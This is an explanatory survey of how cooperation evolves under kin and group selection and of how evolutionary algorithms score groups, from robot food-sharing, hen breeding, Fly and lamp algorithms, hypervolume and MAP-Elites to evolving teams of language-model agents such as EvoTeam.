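The character z can be any measurable trait. Here it is 1 for a helper and 0 for a non-helper, so its average z̄ is the share of helpers. Fitness w is an agent's number of offspring divided by the population's average, which is 3. The covariance measures how strongly being a helper is associated with leaving more offspring. The last term measures differences in z between parents and offspring, and is zero here because offspring behave like their parents.

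When the population consists of groups of equal size, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + E[Cov(w, z) within each group]

W and Z are a group's average fitness and its share of helpers. For the first group these are 1.4 and 0.8, and for the second 0.6 and 0.2. The part between groups is therefore:

[(1.4 − 1)(0.8 − 0.5) + (0.6 − 1)(0.2 − 0.5)] / 2 = 0.12

Within each group, helping lowers relative fitness by 1/3 and the variance of z is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the part within groups is −1/3 × 0.16 = −0.053. Adding the part between groups gives 0.067, which is the rise in the share of helpers from 50% to 56.7%. If each group had 5 helpers, the part between groups would be zero and only the loss within groups would remain.

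Scientific American's *Individual versus Group in Natural Selection* quotes a rule of thumb from the biologists David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson: "Selfishness beats altruism within groups. Altruistic groups beat selfish groups." In its example, bacteria secrete a polymer that lets them form floating mats at the surface of a liquid, near the oxygen. Bacteria that make no polymer save energy and multiply faster, but if there are too many of them, the mat sinks and all the bacteria die.

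The equation is an identity, so it describes any change correctly but does not identify the cause. Suppose nobody helps anybody, and fast agents leave 3 offspring while slow ones leave 1. If one group of 10 has 8 fast agents and another group of 10 has 2, the share of fast agents rises from 50% to 75%, and 9 of those 25 percentage points fall in the between-group term. Yet the groups have no effect on anyone's success; one just contains more fast agents. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) makes the same general point, that individual selection can contribute to differences between groups. A large covariance between groups therefore does not prove that cooperation is evolving.

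### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton approached altruism from the helper's side. His rule from 1964 states that helping spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others and r is their relatedness to the helper. Relatedness is often introduced through family trees, as the chance that two relatives share a gene by descent, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. In Gardner's more general version it is a statistical measure of how much more similar an agent's partners are to it than the population average.

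In the two-group example, each helper adds 0.5 offspring to every member of its group, including itself. Helping costs the helper 1 offspring, so its net cost c is 0.5, and the other nine members gain b = 4.5 in total. On average, 64% of a helper's groupmates are helpers, compared with 36% of a non-helper's. The difference is the relatedness, r = 0.29. Helping spreads because rb is 1.3, which is greater than c. With 5 helpers in each group, a helper has 4 helpers among its nine groupmates and a non-helper has 5. Relatedness is then −0.11, and helping declines.

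Helping spreads here whenever r exceeds c/b = 0.11. It is enough that the benefits go disproportionately to other helpers, even if the agents neither recognise relatives nor intend to benefit them.

Biologists have rarely tested the rule with exact numbers, because costs and benefits are hard to measure in nature. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, needed data from a long-term study to find that birds which helped raise others' chicks were less likely to survive. In a simulation, the experimenter can set the costs and benefits.

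### Robots that could keep or share their food

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, simulated groups of eight small robots that pushed eight food items to a white wall. A genome of 33 numbers set the connections of each robot's neural network. Two of the network's outputs controlled the wheels, and a third determined whether the robot kept or shared the items it delivered. A robot earned c points for each item it kept and none for each item it shared, which instead gave b/7 points to each of the other seven robots.

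The program selected robots by their own points, including those they received from others, and never used a group score. Each population had 1,600 robots in 200 groups. The researchers set relatedness by the number of copies in a group:

| Robots in a group of eight | Relatedness |
|---|---|
| Eight copies of one genome | 1 |
| Seven copies and one other | 0.75 |
| Six copies and two others | 0.54 |
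| Two sets of three copies and one of two | 0.25 |
| Eight chosen at random | 0 |

They combined these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit (c/b), the lowest being 0.01, and evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the 25 conditions. The share of items that robots gave away started at about half, then rose close to 100% whenever r was greater than c/b and fell close to zero whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, sharing did not differ significantly from its starting level on average, but it varied more than ten times as much between populations as in the other conditions. Random drift would produce this pattern when selection favours neither keeping nor sharing.

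The rule held even though the robots did not meet several assumptions that biologists often make when deriving it, including that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. Over 40% of the single mutations that Waibel and colleagues introduced changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene.

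They still assumed that sharing always cost c and gave b, whatever the other robots did. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence for the rule when costs and benefits add together, but does not test tasks in which two helpers together achieve more than twice as much as one.

Later simulations showed the same contrast between relatives and strangers. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory worked in pairs. Helping evolved to high levels when every robot's partner was a clone, but stayed very low in all ten runs when partners were drawn at random from a population of 100. The randomly paired robots helped less often than they would have by chance, so they had evolved to avoid helping. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* also treats the robot research as a quantitative confirmation of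 Hamilton's rule, but it describes the 2009 experiments, in which the arena held small and large tokens. The quantitative test was the 2011 experiment, in which robots chose whether to share.

### Are kin selection and group selection the same?

Hamilton's rule is the basis of kin selection, which explains altruism by its benefits to relatives that carry the same genes. Group selection explains it by the greater success of groups with more altruists. Biologists argued for decades about which explanation was right. Gardner thinks there was little to argue about, because both explanations divide up the same covariance.

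The two-group example supports this. In the group account, competition within groups takes 5.3 percentage points from helpers and differences between groups add 12. In the kin account, the helpers' net loss from their own helping subtracts 4.2 points and the help they receive from groupmates adds 10.8. Both accounts give the same rise of 6.7 points. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* notes that both also need helpers to meet other helpers more often than they would by chance. This makes groups differ more from one another in the group account and directs help towards other helpers in the kin account.

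Two exact descriptions of a change can still differ in how well they explain it. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that the problem arises when effects interact. Suppose agents meet in pairs with r = 0.25. Helping costs 1 and gives the partner 2, so rb is 0.5 and the rule predicts that helping will decline. Now suppose two helpers who meet each gain 1 more. If p is the share of helpers in the population, helping spreads when:

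0.25 × 2 + (0.75p + 0.25) × 1 > 1

This is true if more than a third of the population already helps, so no single answer based on the original cost and benefit can be right for every population. Re-estimating b and c for each population with a statistical regression makes the rule always predict the right direction. But the estimates change with the share of helpers, so they no longer measure the cost and benefit of one act of helping. Van Veelen prefers a longer rule with a separate term for the interaction.

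Van Veelen (2020) argued in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong and that not all group selection is kin selection. The claim about direction is compatible with the 2025 result if b and c are fixed payoffs in one case and regression estimates in the other. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012) reports a simple model in which the supposed equivalence fails. *Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* takes the middle position that the two are equivalent as statistical descriptions, but that this equivalence leaves open what causes the change.

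Most recent work seems closer to this middle position than to either extreme. Of the 94 studies that Martins and Nomura reviewed, 68 discussed equivalence. Twelve accepted it without qualification, 53 accepted it only in some cases or denied that it settled which explanation was better, and three rejected it. One author classified all the studies, so another reader might have counted some differently, but outright rejection was clearly rare.

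Martins and Nomura also distinguish models in which groups affect how well their members reproduce from models in which the groups themselves reproduce. This distinction matters more to an algorithm designer than the name of the theory, because it determines whether the program copies individual members or whole groups.

### Breeding hens by the cage

Farm animals provide a large-scale test of selection on groups. Hens in shared cages may peck and even kill one another, so the hen that lays the most eggs may do so partly by harming the others. In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). The table shows how the selected line changed over a year in these cages.

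| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

The fall in deaths took only four generations, from the second to the sixth, and most of it came by the third. By the sixth generation, the selected hens died at about the same rate as unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%).

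The unselected hens lived in single cages, so this comparison cannot separate genetic improvement from changes in the shared cages over the years. After seven generations, Craig and Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, made a fairer comparison by housing selected, unselected and commercial hens in both single cages and cages of twelve. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, report that the selected hens had significantly better plumage than the other two stocks in shared cages, which is evidence of a genetic change in behaviour. However, the cagemates were relatives, so the result is not evidence for group selection over kin selection.

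Ellen and colleagues explain why choosing the best individuals can fail. They define an animal's total breeding value in a group of n as:

TBV = A_D + (n − 1)A_S

A_D is the effect of an individual's genes on its own performance, and A_S is their effect on each groupmate. If a hen's genes add 10 days to her own life but take 3 days from each of eight cagemates, her total breeding value is 10 − 24 = −14 days. Individual selection would still favour her, so the population's survival could fall.

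Using estimates from crossbred hens, the researchers predicted how survival would change in one generation under equally strong selection:

| Cagemates | Selecting individuals | Selecting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 days | +10.5 days |
| Half sisters | 0 days | +17.5 days |
| Full sisters | +8.1 days | +24.1 days |

Relatedness can therefore prevent individual selection from backfiring, but group selection works better in every row. In purebred hens, the estimates did not show the same conflict between a hen's survival and that of her cagemates. With unrelated cagemates, the predicted gains were almost identical, at 9.7 days for individual selection and 9.6 for group selection.

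Later experiments mostly agreed with the theory, but few had results as dramatic as Muir's. Quail selected for weight in family groups gained 1.30 grams per round of selection, compared with 0.13 grams in unrelated groups, and fewer of them died. A hen-breeding experiment under commercial conditions produced lines that differed in survival by 26 to 29 days. However, the line bred for high survival survived 12 fewer days than unselected hens in one of the three generations that allowed a comparison. Selection was weak because the breeders had to choose parents before they knew much about survival. In pigs, one generation of selection for better effects on groupmates' growth did not change growth, but the pigs bit one another less.

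Choosing whole families also increases inbreeding. An evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly copies the best group of clones loses variety in the same way.

### Who is grouped, how often and what reproduces

Suppose a program pools all the offspring in the two-group example and divides them randomly into new groups of ten. If half are helpers, a helper leaves 2.75 offspring on average and a non-helper 3.25, so the share of helpers falls to 46% in one generation. If each group instead consists of ten clones, every member of a helping group leaves 5 offspring and every member of a non-helping group leaves 1, so the share of helpers rises from 50% to 83%. Cloning teammates has this effect even when selection acts on individuals, which helps explain why clones did best in the third foraging task of 2009.

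Keeping the original groups permanently apart does not work either. The overall share of helpers would reach 64% in the third generation, when the more successful group would make up almost the entire population. But non-helpers would keep spreading within that group, and the share of helpers would fall to 45% by the sixth generation. The program has to keep creating groups with different shares of helpers, for example by starting each new group from a few parents.

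In a model that Nowak describes, groups do this by splitting. Individuals reproduce within their group, and a group that reaches its maximum size can split in two, replacing another group. Helpers can then evolve if:

b/c > 1 + n/m

Here n is the maximum group size and m is the number of groups. With groups of up to ten, the benefit must be more than 6 times the cost if there are two groups, but only more than 1.1 times if there are 100. Many small groups are therefore better than a few large ones. The formula assumes that selection is weak and groups rarely split, so it is only a rough guide to choosing the size and number of groups.

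A program can also copy whole groups. If it copies the groups with 8 and 2 helpers in proportion to their totals of 42 and 18, the share of helpers becomes 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. This rise of 12 percentage points equals the between-group term of the Price equation. The loss within groups disappears because members no longer compete with their teammates to reproduce. Randomly formed groups differ somewhat by chance, so selecting groups can work even when their members are unrelated. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment on flour beetles in which selection among randomly formed groups could raise or lower population size, while selecting individuals to increase population size reduced it.

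A breeder can also use an intermediate score that adds g times the sum of the groupmates' performance to each animal's own. At g = 0 this is individual selection, and at g = 1 every member receives the group's sum, one of the simplest aggregating functions. In randomly formed groups of ten, as in the example, helping lowers an agent's own result by 0.5 and raises its groupmates' results by a total of 4.5, so helping raises the agent's score if g exceeds 0.11. Relatedness must exceed the same value for helping to be favoured when selection uses only individual results. In Ellen and colleagues' formula for the accuracy of selection, g and relatedness, r, have interchangeable roles in the numerator. A designer can therefore encourage helping by making teammates more alike, by giving teammates' results more weight, or both.

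*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* points out that breeders used to weight family averages for a different reason, to cancel out environmental noise when animals did not affect one another. A weight on the family average that reduces noise well may be too small to support costly help.

### Groups that evolve their own structure

Most multilevel algorithms require the designer to decide in advance what a group is. Wu's doctoral thesis, *A Route to the Evolution of Cooperation* (2011), presents an algorithm that starts with separate individuals and builds groups during evolution. A cooperation operator combines individuals into groups according to preset rules, and groups can become parts of larger groups. Variation and selection act at every level, and a further selection step determines which level evolves next and controls how far the hierarchy grows.

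Wu first tested the algorithm on a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, where each player does better by not cooperating, but all do better if everyone cooperates. Cooperation emerged and persisted more easily than in other models of group selection. In a test of division of labour, groups with all the required skills evolved from independent individuals, even when some skills earned more than others. On string-covering and classification problems, the algorithm evolved faster and found more accurate solutions than other cooperative algorithms, and it did so without a designer dividing up the work.

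The Prisoner's Dilemma is the direct test of helping that lowers the helper's own fitness. The string-covering and classification results are evidence that the algorithm can find useful parts and combine them, but a part can be useful without losing fitness. The designer still has to supply the rules for forming groups and a score for each level.

### Evolving agents that want to help

When agents also learn during their lives, evolution may favour helping while each agent learns from its own rewards to stop. Wang and colleagues studied this conflict with their evolved reward networks, drawing groups of five from a population of 50 agents. Each game lasted 1,000 steps, and 500 games ran in parallel.

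In Cleanup, the game with the polluted water source, the researchers compared random groups with groups of similarly cooperative agents. To form the similar groups, they ranked agents by how often each had cleaned in its previous game. They also compared agents with and without a reward network.

| Groups | Reward network | Result in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total return near zero |
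| Random | One for each agent | No better |
| Similarly cooperative | None | No better |
| Similarly cooperative | One for each agent | High return |
| Random | Shared, selected on the group's return | About as high |

Grouping cooperative agents together did not help alone, probably because every agent still learned that cleaning earned no reward. Agents with a reward network could inherit a motive to clean, and grouping them by behaviour let that motive spread. When the whole group shared one reward network, all its agents had the same motive, so the program did not need to identify the cooperative ones.

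Grouping by behaviour also depends on a reliable sign of cooperation. In Harvest, where agents could overpick the apples, the program ranked agents as more cooperative if they earned less than the group average. An agent that was bad at finding apples would therefore rank highly too. Floreano and colleagues describe a similar weakness in nature. If altruists recognise one another by a visible trait, a mutant that has the trait but isn't altruistic can exploit them.

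Selection on Wang and colleagues' shared reward networks differs from standard group selection because the agents kept moving between groups, and each network had to work with whichever agents it received. They compare such a network to a social norm that can spread independently of the people who follow it. The paper's error bars show variation among agents in a population, not among repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how reliably such networks would evolve again.

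The evolved networks also differed between the games. The researchers think that in Cleanup it was enough for agents to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the network had large weights with opposite signs, which they suggest may have helped prevent overpicking. A fixed rule for mixing individual and group rewards might therefore work in one game and fail in the other.

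## When is the whole population the answer?

The groups discussed so far have mostly been teams inside a larger population, and the program kept only one team at the end of a run. Some algorithms instead output the whole population, or most of it. Their users want a set of rules that covers every situation, a cloud of points that forms an image, or a range of designs to choose from. A member of such a set is valuable only for what it adds to the others, so a second copy of an excellent rule adds nothing.

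### Rule sets and populations of rules

A learning classifier system evolves if-then rules for making decisions or sorting examples into classes. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) distinguishes two traditions. In the Pittsburgh approach, which goes back to Stephen Smith and Kenneth De Jong, each genome is a complete rule set. The program scores these sets and keeps the best one, as it would with genomes that describe whole teams. In the Michigan approach, which John Holland started, each genome is a single rule and the whole population is the rule set.

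*A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014) describes Holland's first system, CS-1. A rule's condition was a string of 0s, 1s and #s, where # matches either digit, so the condition 1#0 applies to the inputs 100 and 110. The program collected all the rules that matched the current input and chose its response from among them. A rule's fitness was the reward it predicted.

Predicted reward is a poor measure of what a rule adds to the population. Suppose the right action earns 1,000 points in one situation and 100 in another, and the population has a perfect rule for each. If selection is proportional to predicted reward, the rule for the 1,000-point situation becomes a parent ten times as often. The rule for the 100-point situation can die out, even though no other rule handles that situation.

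XCS, which Stewart Wilson introduced in 1995, became the most popular Michigan system. *XCS Classifier System with Experience Replay* (2020) explains that XCS scores a rule by how accurately it predicts its reward, compared with other rules for the same situations. Both rules in the example therefore score equally well. XCS is also more likely to delete rules from situations that many rules already cover. It therefore outputs a group of rules without computing a joint fitness function. The rules divide up the problem because they compete mainly with others that do the same job.

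Michigan populations can be large. *Adapting Rule Representation With Four-Parameter Beta Distribution for Learning Classifier Systems* (2025) reports populations that averaged between about 1,370 and 1,730 rules on one data set, depending on the rule encoding. Far fewer rules take part in any one decision, and the program can remove inaccurate and redundant rules after training.

Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023) say in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that Pittsburgh systems can produce more compact rule sets, but need more computing and are more complicated to design. SupRB, a newer Pittsburgh-style system, searches separately for good rules and for a good combination of them. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Classifier Systems as Universal Approximators* (2026) lists SupRB's results alongside those of XCS-type systems, but the settings differed too much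 for a statistical comparison.

### Flies that form an image

"Parisian" evolution also builds its answer from many members of one population, but it adds a score for the population as a whole. In *Polar IFS+Parisian Genetic Programming=Efficient IFS Inverse Problem Solving*, Collet, Lutton and colleagues (2000) used it to find sets of functions that generate a given fractal image. They scored each function partly by its contribution to the set and reported a drastic cut in computing time. A Parisian algorithm usually has a global fitness for the population, a local fitness for each member, and a way to stop members from clustering in one part of the search space.

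The best-known example is the Fly algorithm, in which each member, or "fly", is a point in three-dimensional space. It was originally meant to help robots see. *Applying Evolutionary Optimisation to Robot Obstacle Avoidance* describes a version that drives the flies onto the surfaces of objects in front of two cameras. A fly scores well if the images from both cameras are consistent with a surface at its position. This score is individual because whether a point lies on a surface does not depend on the other flies.

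A fly's worth does depend on the others in positron emission tomography (PET), a medical scan that locates a radioactive substance in the body. The scanner measures the combined radiation from many places, and the program has to work out where it came from. Abbood, Lavauzelle and colleagues (2017), in *Voxelisation in the 3-D Fly Algorithm for PET*, treat each fly as a small radioactive source. If Y is the scanner's data and P(F) is the data that a population F would produce, the global error is the average squared difference over the n measurements:

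E(F) = ‖Y − P(F)‖² / n

The local score of fly i is the increase in error when the program removes that fly:

M(i) = E(F without i) − E(F)

This has the same form as a difference evaluation, with the sign reversed because lower error is better.

The program picks flies at random and keeps those whose local score is above a threshold. It replaces each of the others with a slightly altered copy of a good fly or with a new fly in a random position. When few bad flies are left, the program doubles the population by adding a mutated copy of every fly, and it stops when two doublings in a row bring no improvement.

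Deleting all the flies with negative local scores at the end can increase the error, because each score is correct only while the other flies stay. Suppose two detectors measured 3 and 2 units of radiation, and each has three flies that supply one unit each. The error is (0² + 1²)/2 = 0.5. Removing any one fly at the second detector would reduce the error to zero, so all three flies there have a local score of −0.5. But removing all three would leave that detector with nothing and raise the error to 2.

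Abbood and colleagues found the same effect in 15 reconstructions. The data from all the flies had a correlation of 99.27% with the scanner's data, compared with 91.40% for the good flies alone. The difference was much smaller when they compared an example reconstruction with the true image, at 82.74% for all the flies and 82.24% for the good ones. Keeping every fly filled gaps but blurred edges. They got a better image, with a correlation of 92.79%, by keeping all the flies and drawing each as a soft blob, made wider if its local score was low. The local scores were therefore more useful for measuring confidence than for choosing which flies to delete.

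### Lamps in a square room

A Parisian program has to find only one small part at a time, which should help more as the number of parts grows. Tonda, Lutton and Squillero (2011), in *Lamps*, tested this with a simple problem. The program has to light a square room with identical circular lamps, using this score:

G = (lit area − W × area lit by more than one lamp) / area of the room

The weight W sets the penalty for overlap. In one example, four lamps can light the whole room, but each wastes some light outside it. Moving one lamp inwards until all its light falls inside the room improves that lamp's individual performance, but leaves part of the room unlit.

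Tonda and colleagues compared three programs. The classical one put a complete arrangement of lamps in each genome. "Group evolution" evolved lamps and groups of lamps side by side. The Parisian program had one lamp per genome and used the whole population as the arrangement. It tested each new lamp either as an addition or as a replacement for a poor one, and accepted it if G improved. Lamps in the arrangement scored 2, switched-off lamps scored 1, and rejected lamps scored 0.

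All three programs could test the same number of lamps. The table gives the average final G for rooms of different sizes, with room size measured in multiples of the area one lamp can light.

| Room size | Classical | Group evolution | Parisian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.836 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.779 |
| 20 | 0.680 | 0.697 | 0.762 |
| 100 | 0.558 | 0.565 | 0.687 |

The Parisian program did worst in the smallest room and best in the large ones. In the largest, it lit 87% of the floor, compared with 73% for the other two programs. It also needed about 5,300 lamp tests to reach an acceptable arrangement, while the classical program needed about 29,600. The results are averages of 100 runs, or ten for the largest room. The room size at which the Parisian program takes the lead is uncertain, because the paper also gives a classical average of 0.780 for size 10, which would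 make that result a tie.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of giving each lamp its own genome. The Parisian program also checked each new lamp against the current arrangement, which gave it information that the classical program lacked. Tonda and colleagues attribute the Parisian program's success to this extra information and call the method "quick and dirty". They suggest using it to find a rough arrangement, then refining the result with group evolution.

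When the Parisian program chose a lamp to remove, it also used fitness sharing, which divides a member's score by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

shared fitness = local fitness / (1 + Σ sh(d))

The sum covers the other lamps. For a lamp at distance d, sh(d) is 1 − d/2r if d is less than 2r, where r is the radius of a lamp's light, and zero otherwise. A lamp with a local fitness of 2 and no neighbours keeps its 2. If another lamp is one radius away, it gets 2/1.5 = 1.33, and if the other lamp is in the same place, it gets 1. (The printed formula omits the 1 in the denominator, so a lamp with no neighbours would cause a division by zero.)

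Fitness sharing rewards a lamp for being far from other lamps, whether or not it lights a dark part of the room. A lamp in a corner may have no neighbours and still waste three quarters of its light outside the room. Unlike G, the sharing formula does not account for this waste.

### The area a set of solutions covers

Many design problems have conflicting goals, such as making a car both light and strong. There is usually no single best design, so the program searches for a set of good compromises. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

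The hypervolume of a set of solutions is the size of the region that at least one of them matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. Thakar and colleagues used it to credit members of teams, but it is more commonly used to score a population of complete solutions.

Suppose three solutions score (1,4), (3,3) and (4,1) on two goals, where higher is better, and the reference point is the origin. Each solution covers a rectangle, and the rectangles overlap. Divided into vertical strips from left to right, their combined area is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11.

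| Solution | Area of its rectangle | Area that only it covers |
|---|---|---|
| (1,4) | 4 | 1 |
| (3,3) | 9 | 4 |
| (4,1) | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | 17 | 6 |

Neither column adds up to 11. The rectangles count shared areas more than once, and the marginal contributions in the last column leave them out. An area of 5 lies in at least two rectangles, so removing any one solution would not lose it. If (3,3) disappeared, the contributions of the other two would rise from 1 to 3 each. The contributions rank the solutions by how much the set would lose without each one, but they do not divide up its total. One number per member is not enough to compute the hypervolume, just as it is not enough to count the different sites that a team of rovers observed.

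*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes how the SMS-EMOA algorithm selects on this measure. The algorithm adds one new solution at a time and sorts the population into layers. The best layer holds the solutions that no other solution dominates. The algorithm then discards the solution in the worst layer that contributes least to the hypervolume. If no solution in the population dominates another, discarding this one preserves as much hypervolume as possible.

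If the program adds (3.5,2.5) to the example, the new solution contributes 0.75 and the contribution of (4,1) falls to 0.5. The program then drops (4,1), and the total rises to 11.25. The set loses its best result on the first goal because extreme solutions contribute little with this reference point. With (−1,−1) as the reference point, as in *Near-Tight Runtime Guarantees for Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024), (4,1) would contribute 1, and the program would drop the new solution instead. The reference point is therefore part of the group's goal, and a designer has to choose it as carefully as the weights in any other joint fitness function.

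Replacing one solution at a time can also leave the population stuck when a better set requires several changes at once. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) found evidence of this in some problems with three goals.

### When variety is the goal

Selection by hypervolume produces varied solutions because a duplicate covers no new area. Quality-diversity search makes variety an explicit goal. It is used to find a large collection of solutions that behave differently and are each good of their kind.

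The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer chooses features that describe how a solution behaves and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell holds the best solution found so far with those features. In *DEI* (2026), for example, the solutions are small programs that fight one another in a computer's memory. One axis of the grid is how much of the memory a program touches, and the other combines its code length with how long it survives.

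A new solution enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. A solution that scores 70 can therefore survive in an empty cell, while one that scores 79 is discarded because its cell already holds an 80. If scores are positive, every accepted solution raises this total:

G = Σ (best score in each occupied cell)

The group score in the rover simulation had the same form, with sites in place of cells. Cells do not overlap, unlike rectangles in a hypervolume, so each solution's marginal contribution is its full score and the contributions add up to G.

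This G is only as useful as the grid, because an empty cell may represent a kind of behaviour that nobody needs, whereas the sites in the rover task had value to the user. *Diversified Residual Symbolic Regression* (2026) gives a good reason to fill the cells anyway: users can choose from the collection later, without stating all their preferences before the search. Variety also helps a search reach solutions it would otherwise miss, and *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) recommends these methods for problems with many peaks or misleading scores.

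Grids become impractical with many features, since ten features with ten values each would need ten billion cells. Dominated Novelty Search, a 2025 method, doesn't use a grid. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that a solution survives if it is unlike the others or if few of its neighbours are better.

### Variety that serves a stated goal

A set of problem-solving methods can have a more definite goal. *EoH-S* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write heuristics, short programs that make quick decisions, such as which bin to put the next item in. The algorithm keeps ten heuristics and outputs all ten. It scores the set by taking the best result from any of the ten on each of many test problems, then averaging those results.

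In this invented example, each number shows how far a heuristic's result is from a reference solution, so lower is better.

| Heuristic | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| R | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| S | 9 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose a program can keep two heuristics. The two with the best averages, P and Q, score 4 as a set (lower is better), because Q never beats P. Liu and colleagues' program also starts with P, but then adds the heuristic that improves the set most. Adding either R or S gives a score of 2.5. The best pair is R and S, which scores 1, but the program misses it because it starts with P.

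The loss from this shortcut is limited. Liu and colleagues prove that adding a heuristic never makes a set's score worse, and that a heuristic improves the score no more when the set already includes additional heuristics. Together, these properties guarantee that choosing ten heuristics one at a time achieves at least 59% of the best possible improvement over the best single heuristic in the pool.

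The algorithm also encourages variety by giving the language model the two existing heuristics whose results differ most and asking for one different from both. It creates some of the new heuristics this way. Liu and colleagues removed this step and the selection by contribution in separate tests, so the effect of seeking variety can be distinguished from the effect of choosing heuristics for what they add to the set. The table gives the average excess over the theoretical minimum number of bins.

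| Version | Excess |
|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 3.26% |
| Without asking for different heuristics | 3.35% |
| Keeping the best averages instead of the best contributions | 3.73% |
| Ten best heuristics from a rival method, ReEvo | 3.71% |

Without selection by contribution, the algorithm lost its whole advantage over ReEvo. Asking for different heuristics had little effect, about as much as changing the population size. This is good evidence that the group's goal mattered more than variety in itself, although the test covered only one task and the main experiments used three runs per method.

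The full algorithm also did better on new problems. For travelling salesman problems with 50 to 500 cities, its gap to the reference tours was 27% to 49% smaller than that of the best rival set of ten. The paper's text gives this reduction as 50% to 60%, but its results do not support that figure.

Rewarding variety without a performance goal can favour a worse set. *On the Influence of the Feature Computation Budget on Per-Instance Algorithm Selection* (2026) selects sets of four algorithms by "complementarity", the difference in performance between using the best algorithm for each problem and using the single best one for all problems. If higher scores are better, a set that scores 70 the first way and 50 the second has a complementarity of 20. A set that scores 90 and 88 is better on both, but its complementarity is only 2. The measure suits that study, which needed sets where the choice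 of algorithm matters, but it would be a poor goal for someone who only wants good results.

Other recent methods also select by contribution. *Evolving Parallel Algorithm Portfolios via Potential-Aware Instance Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes one that builds a set by repeatedly adding the algorithm that improves the set most. Algorithms added earlier are more likely to become parents. In a set of four, the chances are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%, in the order the algorithms were added.

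### Sets of solutions and acting teams

Flies, lamps and heuristics do not have to coordinate in time or react to one another. The program can measure a fly's contribution exactly by removing it, because the other flies stay where they are, whereas removing a rover may change the paths the other rovers take.

A set of heuristics can also include a bad member without harming the results, because the user takes the best result for each problem, whereas a bad agent in a team can block its teammates or ruin their work. Even with heuristics, whether a bad member matters depends on how the program uses them. *MuEvo* (2026) describes a method for evolving heuristics whose value depends on which others they work with. The method records how performance changes when one heuristic replaces another, and a language model uses these records to suggest which heuristics help, conflict with or duplicate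 each other.

In Rodriquez and Ghawaly's first study of spiking networks, how well separately evolved members worked together depended on the task. To classify wines, the program added up the outputs of three networks that did not communicate. Single networks averaged 67% accuracy, the best groups of separately evolved networks 73%, and groups evolved together 83%. On the pole-balancing task, groups of separately evolved networks did poorly, while groups evolved together often came close to the maximum score. Rodriquez and Ghawaly's explanation is that control requires the members' preferences to be compatible at every step, whereas classifying each wine is a separate decision.

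Liu and colleagues' guarantee does not extend to teams either, because it holds only if adding a member helps a larger set no more than it would help a smaller one. When a site counts only if several rovers visit it together, the first rover adds nothing by itself and the last one needed adds the site's full value. A program that builds the team one rover at a time would therefore measure no gain from the first rover and have no basis for sending any.

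## How are evolving teams of language-model agents scored?

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, such as a web search or a code editor. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and on the text and software around the model: its role, instructions, memory and tools. Researchers who evolve teams of these agents usually leave the weights alone and change the rest, including which agents belong to the team, where each sends its messages and what the messages must contain. The equivalent of a genome is therefore mostly human-readable text.

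In most of these systems, a language model reads a record of what the agents did, looks for mistakes and rewrites part of the text, whereas a genetic algorithm makes random changes. The record can show which agent went wrong even if the only score is a single failure for the whole team.

### EvoTeam

Cao, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTeam*, describe a system with a pool of agents and a library of teams. Each team has a description of the work it suits, a list of possible members and its own rules for passing on information. Agents keep their skills when they move between teams. For each task, the system does the following:

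1. A language model looks for a suitable team in the library. If there is none, another language model puts together a provisional team.
2. A "chairman" agent recruits some of the team's possible members and divides the task among them.
3. The agents do the work, using the team's rules where they apply, and an evaluator scores the result.
4. Three language models called reflectors read the record and the evaluation. One revises the team's membership, one its rules and one each agent's skills.
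5. A provisional team joins the library if its reflector judges that other tasks could use the same division of work.

EvoTeam has one library, which the reflectors keep revising. It has no selection in the usual evolutionary sense, because it doesn't run rival teams on the same task and keep the better one, or use a numerical score to determine which team survives.

The score is for the whole team, and the reflectors use it as evidence. They are instructed not to change a team merely because it failed once, or an agent's skills because of a bad handoff or a broken tool. Credit therefore depends on how well a language model interprets the record.

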